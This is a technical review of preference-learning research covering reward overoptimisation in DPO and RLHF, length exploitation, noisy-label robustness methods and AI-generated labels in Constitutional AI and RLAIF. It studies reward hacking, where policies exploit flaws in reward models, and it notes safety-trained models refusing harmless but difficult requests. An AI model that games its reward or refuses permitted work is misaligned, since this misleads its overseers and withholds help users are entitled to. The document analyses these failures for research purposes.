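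They tested how peak gain depends on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, log M 99.0% and √M 80.3%. These results are strong evidence against growth as fast as √M, but the fits for log M and √log M are too close to distinguish between them for this proxy. The results for the two larger proxies, which were trained on noise-free labels, favour √log M.

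I doubt the curve shows the effect of the number of comparisons alone. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and trained for one pass in batches of 600. The datasets therefore ranged from two prompts and one update to 1,000 prompts and 500 updates. More varied prompts and longer training could explain part of the gain. They also used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

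### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, that DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a summarisation dataset, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss) at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose KL constraint did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse, so even one full pass can be too long.

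The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less affected. IPO drifted less than the other two methods, as expected from its finite target gap, and showed little or no overoptimisation at the largest model size.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, with the win rate in place of the gold score, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The experiment is good evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, but it does little to establish the exact shape of the curve.

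The usual training statistics did not show when overoptimisation began. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship to the win rate. The probability of the chosen responses fell while the win rate was still rising and kept falling after the win rate began to drop, so a developer can't use it to detect the change either. The practical way to detect it is to sample from the policy during training and have a person or a better model judge the samples.

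DPO's decline may have a different cause from RLHF's. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes it to overfitting a fixed dataset. In its experiments, DPO beat a PPO run that had badly overoptimised its reward model, and the paper's own reinforcement learning method beat both. Xu and colleagues had found that PPO beat DPO in dialogue, which suggests that PPO's lead depends on limiting overoptimisation.

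Later work on DPO, such as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), treats the humped curve as common to this family of methods. However, a KL budget that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports that, in reinforcement learning without a reference model, Pythia 2.8B overoptimised severely at KL divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1B and 6.9B models.

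### Length exploitation

If longer answers in the training pairs are usually better because they contain more information, a reward model can learn to reward length itself. The policy can then keep lengthening its answers after the extra words stop adding information.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the paper's remedy, which rescales the rewards, the average was 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the extra length was evidently not needed for the improvement.

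DPO can exploit length too. Rafailov and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting a response's implicit reward from its length. Length explained more of the variation in reward for smaller models and for runs with tighter KL budgets. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, relies more on the simplest features of the data. Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the win rate still fell at high KL divergence, and the penalty may have made this decline worse.

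Correcting a bias in the reward model may not keep it out of the trained policy if the developer turns the reward scores into preference pairs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) used a reward model trained to counteract length bias. Models trained with DPO and SimPO on preferences derived from its scores still showed a length bias, while models trained with two methods that used the scores directly did not. One possible reason is that a preference label shows which response scored higher but not by how much. If the longer response wins three pairs by 1 point each and loses a fourth by 3 points, the average gap is zero, but three of the four labels favour the longer response.

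The AI judge can also cause longer answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO on preference labels from GPT-4o produced answers about 200 characters longer than DPO on labels from a rule based on the size of the model that wrote each response.

A penalty on length can cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four seeds per setting. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

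Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to another feature that the reward model overrates. A simpler explanation for at least part of it could be that a model under a strict length penalty drops hedges and intermediate reasoning because they use tokens. Either way, the fix would have looked successful if only length had been measured. Lamparth and colleagues also classified 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. They recommend measuring several traits, as well as correctness, on the optimised policy's responses.

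### Ensembles, pessimism and fresh reward models

In Gao and colleagues' curves, a larger reward model reliably reduces overoptimisation. The benefit has been smaller in other work, as Ivison and colleagues found with their 70-billion-parameter reward model. An alternative is to train several reward models and combine their scores, which are expected to differ most where the models had little training data. Suppose that three models score one response 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 0.0, 3.5 and 4.0. The second response has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but a pessimistic rule that uses the lowest score ranks the first one higher.

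An ensemble of reward models doesn't help when the models share a mistake. Three models trained on pairs that favour long answers will probably all overrate long answers. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper whose title includes the finding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Ensembles also take a lot of compute, and *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less. Developers can put several output layers on one shared network, train a separate set of LoRA matrices for each member, or average the weights of several models into one. In one comparison it cites, LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than multiple output layers did. A likely reason is that members that share a whole network also share most of its errors.

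*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n using random network distillation. One network learns to reproduce a fixed random network's outputs on familiar inputs, so a large prediction error marks an input as unfamiliar. The paper proves that this kind of pessimism beats plain best-of-n, but only in a deliberately simplified model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies pessimism to DPO by training an ensemble of small DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data.

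More cautious DPO training, with a higher β, could conceivably lead to more reward hacking later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version online against an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146. I give this result little weight. Three results fall in a given order one time in six by chance, and β also set the KL penalty in the online stage. The gap between proxy and true reward was also negative for most of the training, whereas hacking should make it positive.

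Developers can also replace the reward model as the policy moves. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with fresh labels and a new reward model, would gain βd log k over a single round. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the rounds' distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

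### Memory and the cost of generation

The methods also differ in what a developer has to hold in memory. As a rough guide, training with AdamW in mixed precision takes 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, and a frozen model takes 2. If every network has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value model | reward model, reference model | 252 GB |
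| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a checking program and no KL term | policy | none | 112 GB |
| SimPO or ORPO | policy | none | 112 GB |

These figures exclude activations and any extra copy of the policy used for generation. If the dataset is fixed, a DPO developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and then unload that model, which reduces DPO's memory use to 112 GB.

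PPO therefore differs from the other methods in its memory use, while GRPO and DPO differ from each other mainly in the compute needed to generate responses. Training can process all the tokens of a stored response in parallel, but a policy has to generate a new response one token at a time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 responses to each of 48 prompts per update in its main set-up. Each response could have up to 14,336 tokens, so one update could use up to 11 million tokens.

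Some responses are much longer than others, so GPUs sit idle while the system waits for the longest. Asynchronous training reduces this idle time by running generation and training on separate GPUs. Khatri and colleagues compared two asynchronous methods. In the first, the policy generates a large batch and the trainer makes several updates on it. In the second, PipelineRL, the generating GPUs receive new weights after every update and continue their unfinished responses, so a single response may come from several versions of the policy. The trainer pauses if it gets more than a set number of steps ahead, and a limit of eight worked best. Both methods approached a similar final pass rate, but PipelineRL needed much less compute. Like Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, this suggests that training still works when responses are slightly outdated.

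### Forecasting returns from compute

Khatri and colleagues also asked whether the early part of a reinforcement learning run predicts the rest. They fitted the pass rate on held-out problems, R, as a function of compute, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the run reaches half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a run reaches 90% of its total gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

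Their recipe, ScaleRL, combines PipelineRL, the CISPO loss and several smaller choices. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours followed the prediction closely. This is the largest such test covered here, but it extrapolates over only one doubling of compute, and any saturating curve predicts little change near its ceiling. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours.

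The forecasts are most useful for choosing between methods whose curves cross. Larger batches and longer responses both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short comparison would have led to the wrong choice. Three repeated runs gave a margin of error of about 0.02 on A, so smaller differences mean little. The curves also need refitting for each model. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and Li's rankings also changed with model size.

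The effect of some choices depended on the rest of the recipe. Higher numerical precision in the output layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. CISPO clearly beat DAPO in the early version, but in the finished recipe DAPO reached a similar ceiling more slowly. Khatri and colleagues also tested the disputed practice of dividing GRPO's advantages by their standard deviation. Keeping the division, dropping it and computing the standard deviation over the whole batch all performed about equally well.

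A run's reward ceiling can be estimated only if the run is long enough for reward to level off. Most runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) covered only the early part of the curve, where each tenfold increase in compute added the same amount of reward, so they can't be used to estimate a ceiling.

ScaleRL's curves forecast the pass rate on mathematics and code problems, where a program verifies the answers and training rewards that same pass rate. The preference curves of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues relate quality to KL divergence or the number of comparisons, not to GPU-hours. A sigmoid would probably be the wrong shape for preference training against a fixed reward model. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the gold score also rose and then fell during training,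 which a rising sigmoid can't describe. Forecasting preference rewards would require a curve that can fall, fitted to scores from a judge that the policy isn't trained against.

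## Experiments with wrong and noisy preference labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation with labels that were correct by construction, but labels from people and AI judges are often wrong. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected published estimates of error rates, which ranged from 19% to 37% for crowd workers and from 15% to about 41% for AI judges and reward models.

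### Flipping labels on purpose

To measure the damage from wrong labels, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. They therefore usually start with labels they treat as correct and swap the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of the pairs. They then compare a model trained on the altered data with one trained on the original labels, or with the starting model.

Gao, Alon and Metzler took their correct labels from a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from a 770-million-parameter policy, grouped them into four pairs and labelled the pairs with error rates of up to 50%. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO and counted how often its new responses scored higher than the supervised model's. They ran the experiment on summaries and on assistant dialogues, with five to ten seeds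 per setting.

Raising the label error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained policy still won more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong. Training made it worse than the supervised model only at 50%, where the labels contain no information. A higher β didn't help and sometimes hurt. Filtering out low-confidence pairs helped with some kinds of error.

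The experiments covered three kinds of label error. Random errors affect every pair with the same probability. Stochastic errors come from a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model at some temperature γ, so pairs with similar scores are mislabelled more often. Gaussian errors come from adding normally distributed noise to each response's score before comparing the scores. At equal error rates, all three were about equally harmful.

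The stochastic case shows that the word "noise" is ambiguous here. On the summarisation task, a γ of 0.9 made 20% of the labels wrong and a γ of 1.25 made 25% wrong. At a γ of 1, the plain Bradley–Terry model, roughly 21% of labels would therefore count as errors, even though DPO assumes that labels are generated this way. An error rate of 20% in a real dataset may partly reflect this kind of disagreement over responses of similar quality.

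### Why the damage accelerates

Suppose judges prefer one response with probability p, and a fraction e of the labels then flips at random. The observed share of labels for that response is

e + (1 − 2e)p

which is closer to one half than p, but on the same side of it as long as e is below 0.5. With enough labels, DPO would still rank every pair correctly. It would only separate the responses less, as if β were higher. This may be part of why raising β further didn't help.

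The more serious problem is that a weaker signal takes more data to detect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, bound the error of a corrected version of DPO, for a simplified class of policies, by a term of order

(1/(1 − 2e)) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of pairs. To keep this bound constant, the number of pairs has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². That factor is 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. The win rates above have a similar shape, with little loss at first and then a steep fall, although that experiment used plain DPO.

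### The missing comparison with PPO

Gao, Alon and Metzler didn't train a policy with PPO, and the 2026 flip experiments described below didn't use PPO either. There is some evidence that wrong labels harm reward models too. Chowdhury and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found that reward-model training was sensitive to noisy preferences and got better results than ordinary RLHF by softening the labels. But finding out which method tolerates errors better would require flipping the same labels for both, then training one policy with DPO on the pairs and another with PPO against a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

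Theory doesn't settle whether PPO or DPO is more robust to wrong labels. Random flips shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores just as they shrink DPO's log-ratio gaps, so at the optimum they harm both methods equally. In practice, a developer who rescales the reward to a fixed spread before PPO undoes some of the shrinkage without noticing, while a DPO developer would have to lower β. If Swamy and colleagues are right that a reward model takes fewer examples to learn than a policy, PPO should also be more robust when flips reduce the effective amount of data. But PPO favours responses that the reward model overrates, and a reward model fitted to bad labels overrates more responses.

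### cDPO and rDPO

Write ℓ(a, b) for the DPO loss when a is the chosen response and b the rejected one. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, hedges each label by mixing in the loss for the opposite one:

(1 − e) ℓ(y⁺, y⁻) + e ℓ(y⁻, y⁺)

This is label smoothing, a common technique in classification. For a pair with a single label, the mixture is lowest where σ(margin) = 1 − e. With e = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the log-ratio gap stops growing at about 14, whereas plain DPO puts no limit on it.

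Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this hedge doesn't cancel the effect of the flips. Their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

[(1 − e) ℓ(y⁺, y⁻) − e ℓ(y⁻, y⁺)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, let L be the loss for the correct label and L′ the loss for the swapped one. With probability 1 − e the label is correct, and rDPO gives [(1 − e)L − eL′]/(1 − 2e). With probability e it is flipped, and rDPO gives [(1 − e)L′ − eL]/(1 − 2e). In the average, L has the coefficient

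[(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e) = 1

and L′ has the coefficient

[−(1 − e)e + e(1 − e)] / (1 − 2e) = 0

so the expected loss is L, the clean loss. For the earlier pair with a margin of 0.5, L is 0.474 and L′ is 0.974. With e at 0.2, rDPO gives 0.307 for the correct label and 1.141 for the flipped one, and 0.8 × 0.307 + 0.2 × 1.141 is again 0.474.

The table shows where each loss ends up at a β of 0.1 when 20% of labels flip and many judges label each pair.

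| True preference | DPO gap, no flips | DPO gap | cDPO gap | rDPO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 10 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 90% | 22 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 22 |
| 99% | 46 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 46 |

Flipped labels already shrink the implicit reward gaps that DPO learns between preferred and rejected responses, and cDPO shrinks them further. cDPO may still help by stopping a policy from memorising bad labels, but it doesn't restore the clean preferences.

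The cancellation in rDPO requires the right e, the same for every pair. If the flip rate for some pair is really q, the expected loss is

[(1 − q − e)L + (q − e)L′] / (1 − 2e)

which equals L only when q = e. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the learner knows e and in practice tune it by cross-validation.

rDPO also has a side effect on datasets with one label per pair. Its gradient weight on a pair is

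[(1 − e) σ(−margin) + e σ(margin)] / (1 − 2e)

With e at 0.2, this weight starts at 0.83, compared with 0.5 for DPO and 0.3 for cDPO. As the margin grows, DPO's weight falls to zero and cDPO's turns negative, but rDPO's never drops below 0.33. Over many labels of the same pair, opposing pushes would balance, but with a single label, rDPO keeps pushing the two responses apart for as long as training lasts. rDPO therefore also pushes harder than DPO or cDPO in a short run, which matters for the safety experiments below.

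### Dr. DPO, RE-PO and Hölder-DPO

Other methods try to avoid specifying a flip rate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposes Dr. DPO, which uses distributionally robust optimisation. This technique minimises the largest loss over all datasets within some distance of the observed one, so that the policy doesn't depend on the exact mix of pairs. Applied literally, it would give more weight to the pairs that the policy gets wrong, including the mislabelled ones. But *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Dr. DPO as reducing sensitivity to high-loss pairs, which is desirable if many of them are mislabelled. Dr. DPO has a setting β′ in addition to β.

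*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* distinguishes wrong labels from poor responses, which it calls pointwise noise. In a test on film reviews, it added responses from an unrefined GPT-2 to the supervised training data and left the DPO data unchanged. DPO then reached a lower reward at KL divergences below about 10, but not above that. An experiment that only flips labels wouldn't detect this kind of damage, because no labels were changed here.

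RE-PO estimates how likely each label is to be correct. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give annotator k a reliability η_k and let p be the policy's current probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that the labelled winner is better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the label is correct is

w = pη_k / [pη_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)]

The next update weights the normal loss by w and the swapped loss by 1 − w. The annotator's estimated reliability then moves towards the average w of their labels in the batch, and the cycle repeats.

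With η at 0.9, a label to which the policy gives a probability p of 0.5 has a w of 0.9, and a label with a p of 0.05 has a w of 0.32. The gradient weight is w − p, which is always positive if η is above one half, so the update never reverses direction. This contradicts Cao and colleagues, who write that the swapped loss takes over for very unlikely labels and reverses the update. For the label with a p of 0.05, the weight is 0.27, less than a third of the 0.95 that DPO would apply. RE-PO therefore reduces the influence of labels that contradict the policy, much as KTO does, but it doesn't correct them.

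When a dataset doesn't identify its annotators, Cao and colleagues treat all labels as coming from a single annotator. In their main test, they didn't flip any labels and trained on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives AI-judged win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the length-corrected rate first in each cell and the uncorrected rate second.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
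| Starting model | 29.7 / 29.9 | 21.1 / 16.5 |
| DPO | 40.8 / 42.9 | 28.5 / 28.6 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 41.3 / 42.6 | 29.7 / 27.5 |
| rDPO | 37.3 / 35.4 | 28.1 / 29.1 |
| Hölder-DPO | 39.3 / 38.2 | 30.1 / 28.6 |
| DPO with RE-PO | 44.1 / 46.2 | 35.5 / 33.0 |

Hölder-DPO uses a loss under which the influence of an extreme outlier falls to zero, and it too works without a known flip rate. On Llama-3-8B, Hölder-DPO and rDPO both did worse than plain DPO.

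RE-PO's lead is larger, but it depends on the settings. On Mistral, the length-corrected score of 35.5 used an initial η of 0.9. Starting from 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31, and changing how fast η updates gave scores as low as 30.1. The published settings had the best length-corrected score on the same benchmark that is used for the headline result. This sensitivity is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate of η converges to the true value from any starting point, but they assume a policy that already matches the true preferences. If η had converged early in these runs, its starting value should have mattered little.

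Better evidence comes from MultiPref, a dataset with real disagreements among 227 identified annotators. RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's scores on it from 36.7 / 39.3 to 41.1 / 44.4 and Mistral's from 28.8 / 26.4 to 31.8 / 28.8. These gains are easier to explain because RE-PO can use differences in reliability between annotators, which plain DPO ignores.

### Doubly robust preference optimisation

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses wrong models more than wrong labels. The method estimates how often a new policy's responses would beat the reference policy's, then maximises that estimate minus a KL penalty.

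There are two simple ways to make the estimate. One can sample responses from the new policy and let a fitted preference model compare them with the stored ones, which fails if the preference model is wrong. Or one can reweight the recorded labels by π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which fails if π_ref isn't the distribution that produced the responses. That can easily happen, since many datasets mix responses from several models. The doubly robust estimate takes the preference model's answer and adds, for each stored pair, the correction

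½ (ratio₁ − ratio₂) × (label − prediction)

where the label is 1 if the judge chose the first response and 0 otherwise. If the model predicted 0.6, the judge chose the first response and the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, the correction is 0.2. When the preference model is right, the corrections average out to zero. When the reference policy is right, they cancel the preference model's errors. So the estimate converges to the truth if either one is right. In practice Xu, Ye and colleagues clip large ratios to stabilise training, which gives up some of this protection.

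Flipped labels are different because they affect both the preference model and the correction. Random flips only move the estimated win rate towards one half, and the best policy stays the same, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. If the labels systematically favour the wrong responses, both parts of the estimate will contain that error.

### The 2026 safety tests

Two related projects tested robust variants on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 27,000 training pairs with safety labels. After the first 30% of training, CompassDPO takes a few pairs in each batch with strongly negative margins and mixes in the loss with their preference labels swapped. It also partly caps the highest 30% of losses in the batch. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with up to 30% of the training labels flipped. An AI judge then decided whether the model's response or the dataset's chosen response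 was safer. The pretrained model won 40.2% of these comparisons.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Share of the gain kept at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 40% |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 50% |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 44% |
| IPO | 45.3 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 40% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 74% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 76% |

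The losses that target label noise barely beat DPO, in line with Li's comparison of DPO variants. rDPO's win rate was 2.3 points above DPO's with no labels flipped and 1.1 points above it with 30% flipped. With about 3,000 test pairs, each win rate has a standard error of 0.9 points. A method that corrects for flipped labels should increase its lead over DPO as more labels are flipped, but rDPO's lead did not grow.

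Dr. DPO and CompassDPO did much better, but most of their lead was already present without flipped labels. CompassDPO led DPO by 15.7 points with no labels flipped and by 13.3 points with 30% flipped. DPO lost the fewest points of all six methods, but it started from a low score.

A likely reason for the large gaps is that some methods updated the model more strongly than others. All of them used a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a single pass over the data. Without flipped labels, cDPO had the lowest win rate, DPO the next and rDPO the highest on all three larger models (59.5%, 69.2% and 82.1% on Llama-3-8B). Their gradient weights follow the same order. Stronger updates also tend to score better because a model that refuses more often will usually look safer. On Llama-3.2-3B, the model trained with CompassDPO refused more harmless but difficult requests than the one trained with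 DPO, and the Dr. DPO model refused more still.

Liu, Yang and colleagues report that DPO got worse with larger batches, and suggest that larger batches contain more conflicting signals. But larger batches in a single pass also mean fewer updates, so DPO may have been undertrained. DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or fell in a separate three-epoch run, which is evidence against undertraining, though Tang and colleagues found that such accuracy is a poor guide to how well a policy writes. The experiments lack a DPO baseline whose learning rate, β and training length were tuned as carefully as CompassDPO's settings, which the developers varied on the test set.

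ShaPO, the other project, aims to train policies that stay safe when their weights change slightly. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe to find the 1% of neurons most closely tied to safety. Every fifth step, they shift the weights of those neurons in the direction that most increases the loss, compute the gradient there, and apply it to the original weights. The version with a separate reward model had the highest win rate at every label-flip rate, up to 40%.

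That result doesn't show that the method tolerates flipped labels, because the method, unlike its competitors, had access to clean ones. In this version, the target for each pair comes from a reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels the experiment left intact. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses doesn't change the value of the loss as written, because the target swaps with them.

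The version without a reward model is a fairer test, but the treatment of the weights contributed little by itself there. When Yang, Tao and colleagues added it to plain DPO on Llama-3-8B, the share of responses that one safety judge rated unsafe went from 26.6% to 27.3% on the training distribution and from 28.8% to 26.3% on other benchmarks. Switching from DPO to Dr. DPO, without ShaPO, lowered the share on the training distribution to 4.4%.

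The two papers share several authors and nearly all their baseline results, so they don't confirm each other independently. The only baseline result that differs is Dr. DPO's on Pythia-2.8B, which is 57.4% in one paper and 52.7% in the other with the same reported settings. That unexplained difference is almost twice CompassDPO's 2.5-point lead over Dr. DPO.

### Errors that follow a pattern

None of these flip experiments tests errors that depend on the content of the responses. Even Gao, Alon and Metzler, who chose Gaussian errors to imitate a flawed reward model, drew the error for each response independently, whereas a reward model that overrates long answers overrates nearly all of them.

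A judge that always picks the longer response has an average error rate of 20% on a dataset where the longer response is better in 80% of pairs, so a developer might set e to 0.2 in rDPO. But the judge mislabels every pair where the shorter response is better, so for those pairs q is 1 and the expected loss becomes −0.33L + 1.33L′. rDPO therefore trains towards the wrong response on those pairs harder than DPO would.

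Methods that estimate reliability from the policy's own predictions can't detect this either. Once the policy has learnt to prefer length, its predictions match every label, and RE-PO would estimate the judge's reliability as nearly perfect. A few remaining correct labels for shorter responses would look like outliers, so Dr. DPO would give them less influence and CompassDPO might mix in the swapped loss. To find such errors, a developer needs information from outside the dataset, such as a sample of expert labels or a second judge without the same bias.

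## Experiments that replace human labels with AI labels

Replacing human labellers with one AI model produces labels quickly and cheaply, but any fault in that model affects labels throughout the dataset. The errors are likely to follow a pattern, unlike the randomly flipped labels in most noise experiments.

### Constitutional AI

RLAIF for language models began at Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness. People wrote 16 principles and a few worked examples, which language models used to generate feedback on harmfulness in two phases.

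The first phase starts from a model trained only to be helpful, which tends to comply with harmful requests. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The model then receives one instruction to identify what is harmful in its answer and another to rewrite it. The revised answer advises against the idea as an invasion of privacy. Bai and colleagues collected four such revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, drawing a principle at random for each one. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when told to revise without a critique.

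In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt. A feedback model receives both responses and one of the principles as a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label. Bai and colleagues still used human labels for helpfulness. They combined 135,000 human helpfulness comparisons with about 183,000 AI-labelled comparisons, trained a reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning.

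Probabilities worked much better as labels than 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and restricting them to between 40% and 60% gave the best results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41. For confident labels, this cap is the same as label smoothing with an assumed error rate of 40%.

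Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter assistant less harmful than one trained with RLHF on human harmlessness labels, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using AI labels. The workers who labelled the RLHF data were told only to choose the more harmless response, and they often rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". The workers who judged the finished models were told to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. The two assistants also started from different models.

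Too much training caused problems here as well. The assistant became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same correction would have required new instructions and a new round of labelling.

### Three ways to use an AI judge

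AI labels can train a reward model, as in Constitutional AI, or be used directly in the DPO loss. In both cases, the AI judge produces the labels before policy training starts. A judge can also score each response during training, as the policy generates it. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) call this method direct RLAIF, or d-RLAIF, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

In d-RLAIF, the judge rates a response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives a 20% probability to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the average is 7.1, or about 0.36 after rescaling to the range from −1 to 1. d-RLAIF has no reward model that could go out of date as the policy changes, but the judge has to run throughout training. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, labelling all 92,000 pairs in both orders to train a reward model takes 184,000 calls to the judge. With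 d-RLAIF, eight passes over roughly 117,000 training posts would take about 935,000 shorter calls, about five times as many.

### RLAIF and RLHF compared by people

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of human and AI labels. The policy was the Extra-Small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the AI labels came from the much bigger Large version. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, both the same size as the policy, and optimised against each using REINFORCE with a value model rather than PPO. People then ranked the responses. The length-corrected results below come from a statistical model that predicts the win rate for two responses of equal length.

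| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpful dialogue | Dialogue, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against supervised model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against supervised model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| RLAIF with same-size labeller against supervised model | 68% | 59% | not run | not run |
| d-RLAIF against supervised model | 74% | 65% | 66% | not reported |

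RLAIF and RLHF were close on both tasks, and none of the uncorrected differences between them was statistically significant. On a third task, people rated 64% of the supervised model's responses as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 88% for RLAIF. That measure ignores helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. Lee and colleagues also tested a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, where neither method meaningfully improved on the supervised model after correction for length.

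The AI labels agreed with human ones on 78.0% of summary pairs when the Large model was the judge, and on 62.7% when the Extra-Small model was. The policy trained on the small judge's labels still did nearly as well, at 68% compared with 71%. Lee and colleagues found that this difference was not significant (p = 0.07), and it disappears in the length-corrected figures. In another pair of runs, however, more accurate labels did lead to a better policy. Two prompts for the Large judge gave labels with 76.1% and 78.0% agreement, and people preferred the policy trained on the labels with higher agreement in 59% of comparisons. With so few policies, the relation between label accuracy and final quality remains unclear.

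Training the reward model on human and AI labels together didn't help. The policy trained with it had a 71% win rate over the supervised model, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference isn't significant. Lee and colleagues suggest other combinations that they did not test, such as training with RLAIF first and then collecting human labels on the resulting policy's responses.

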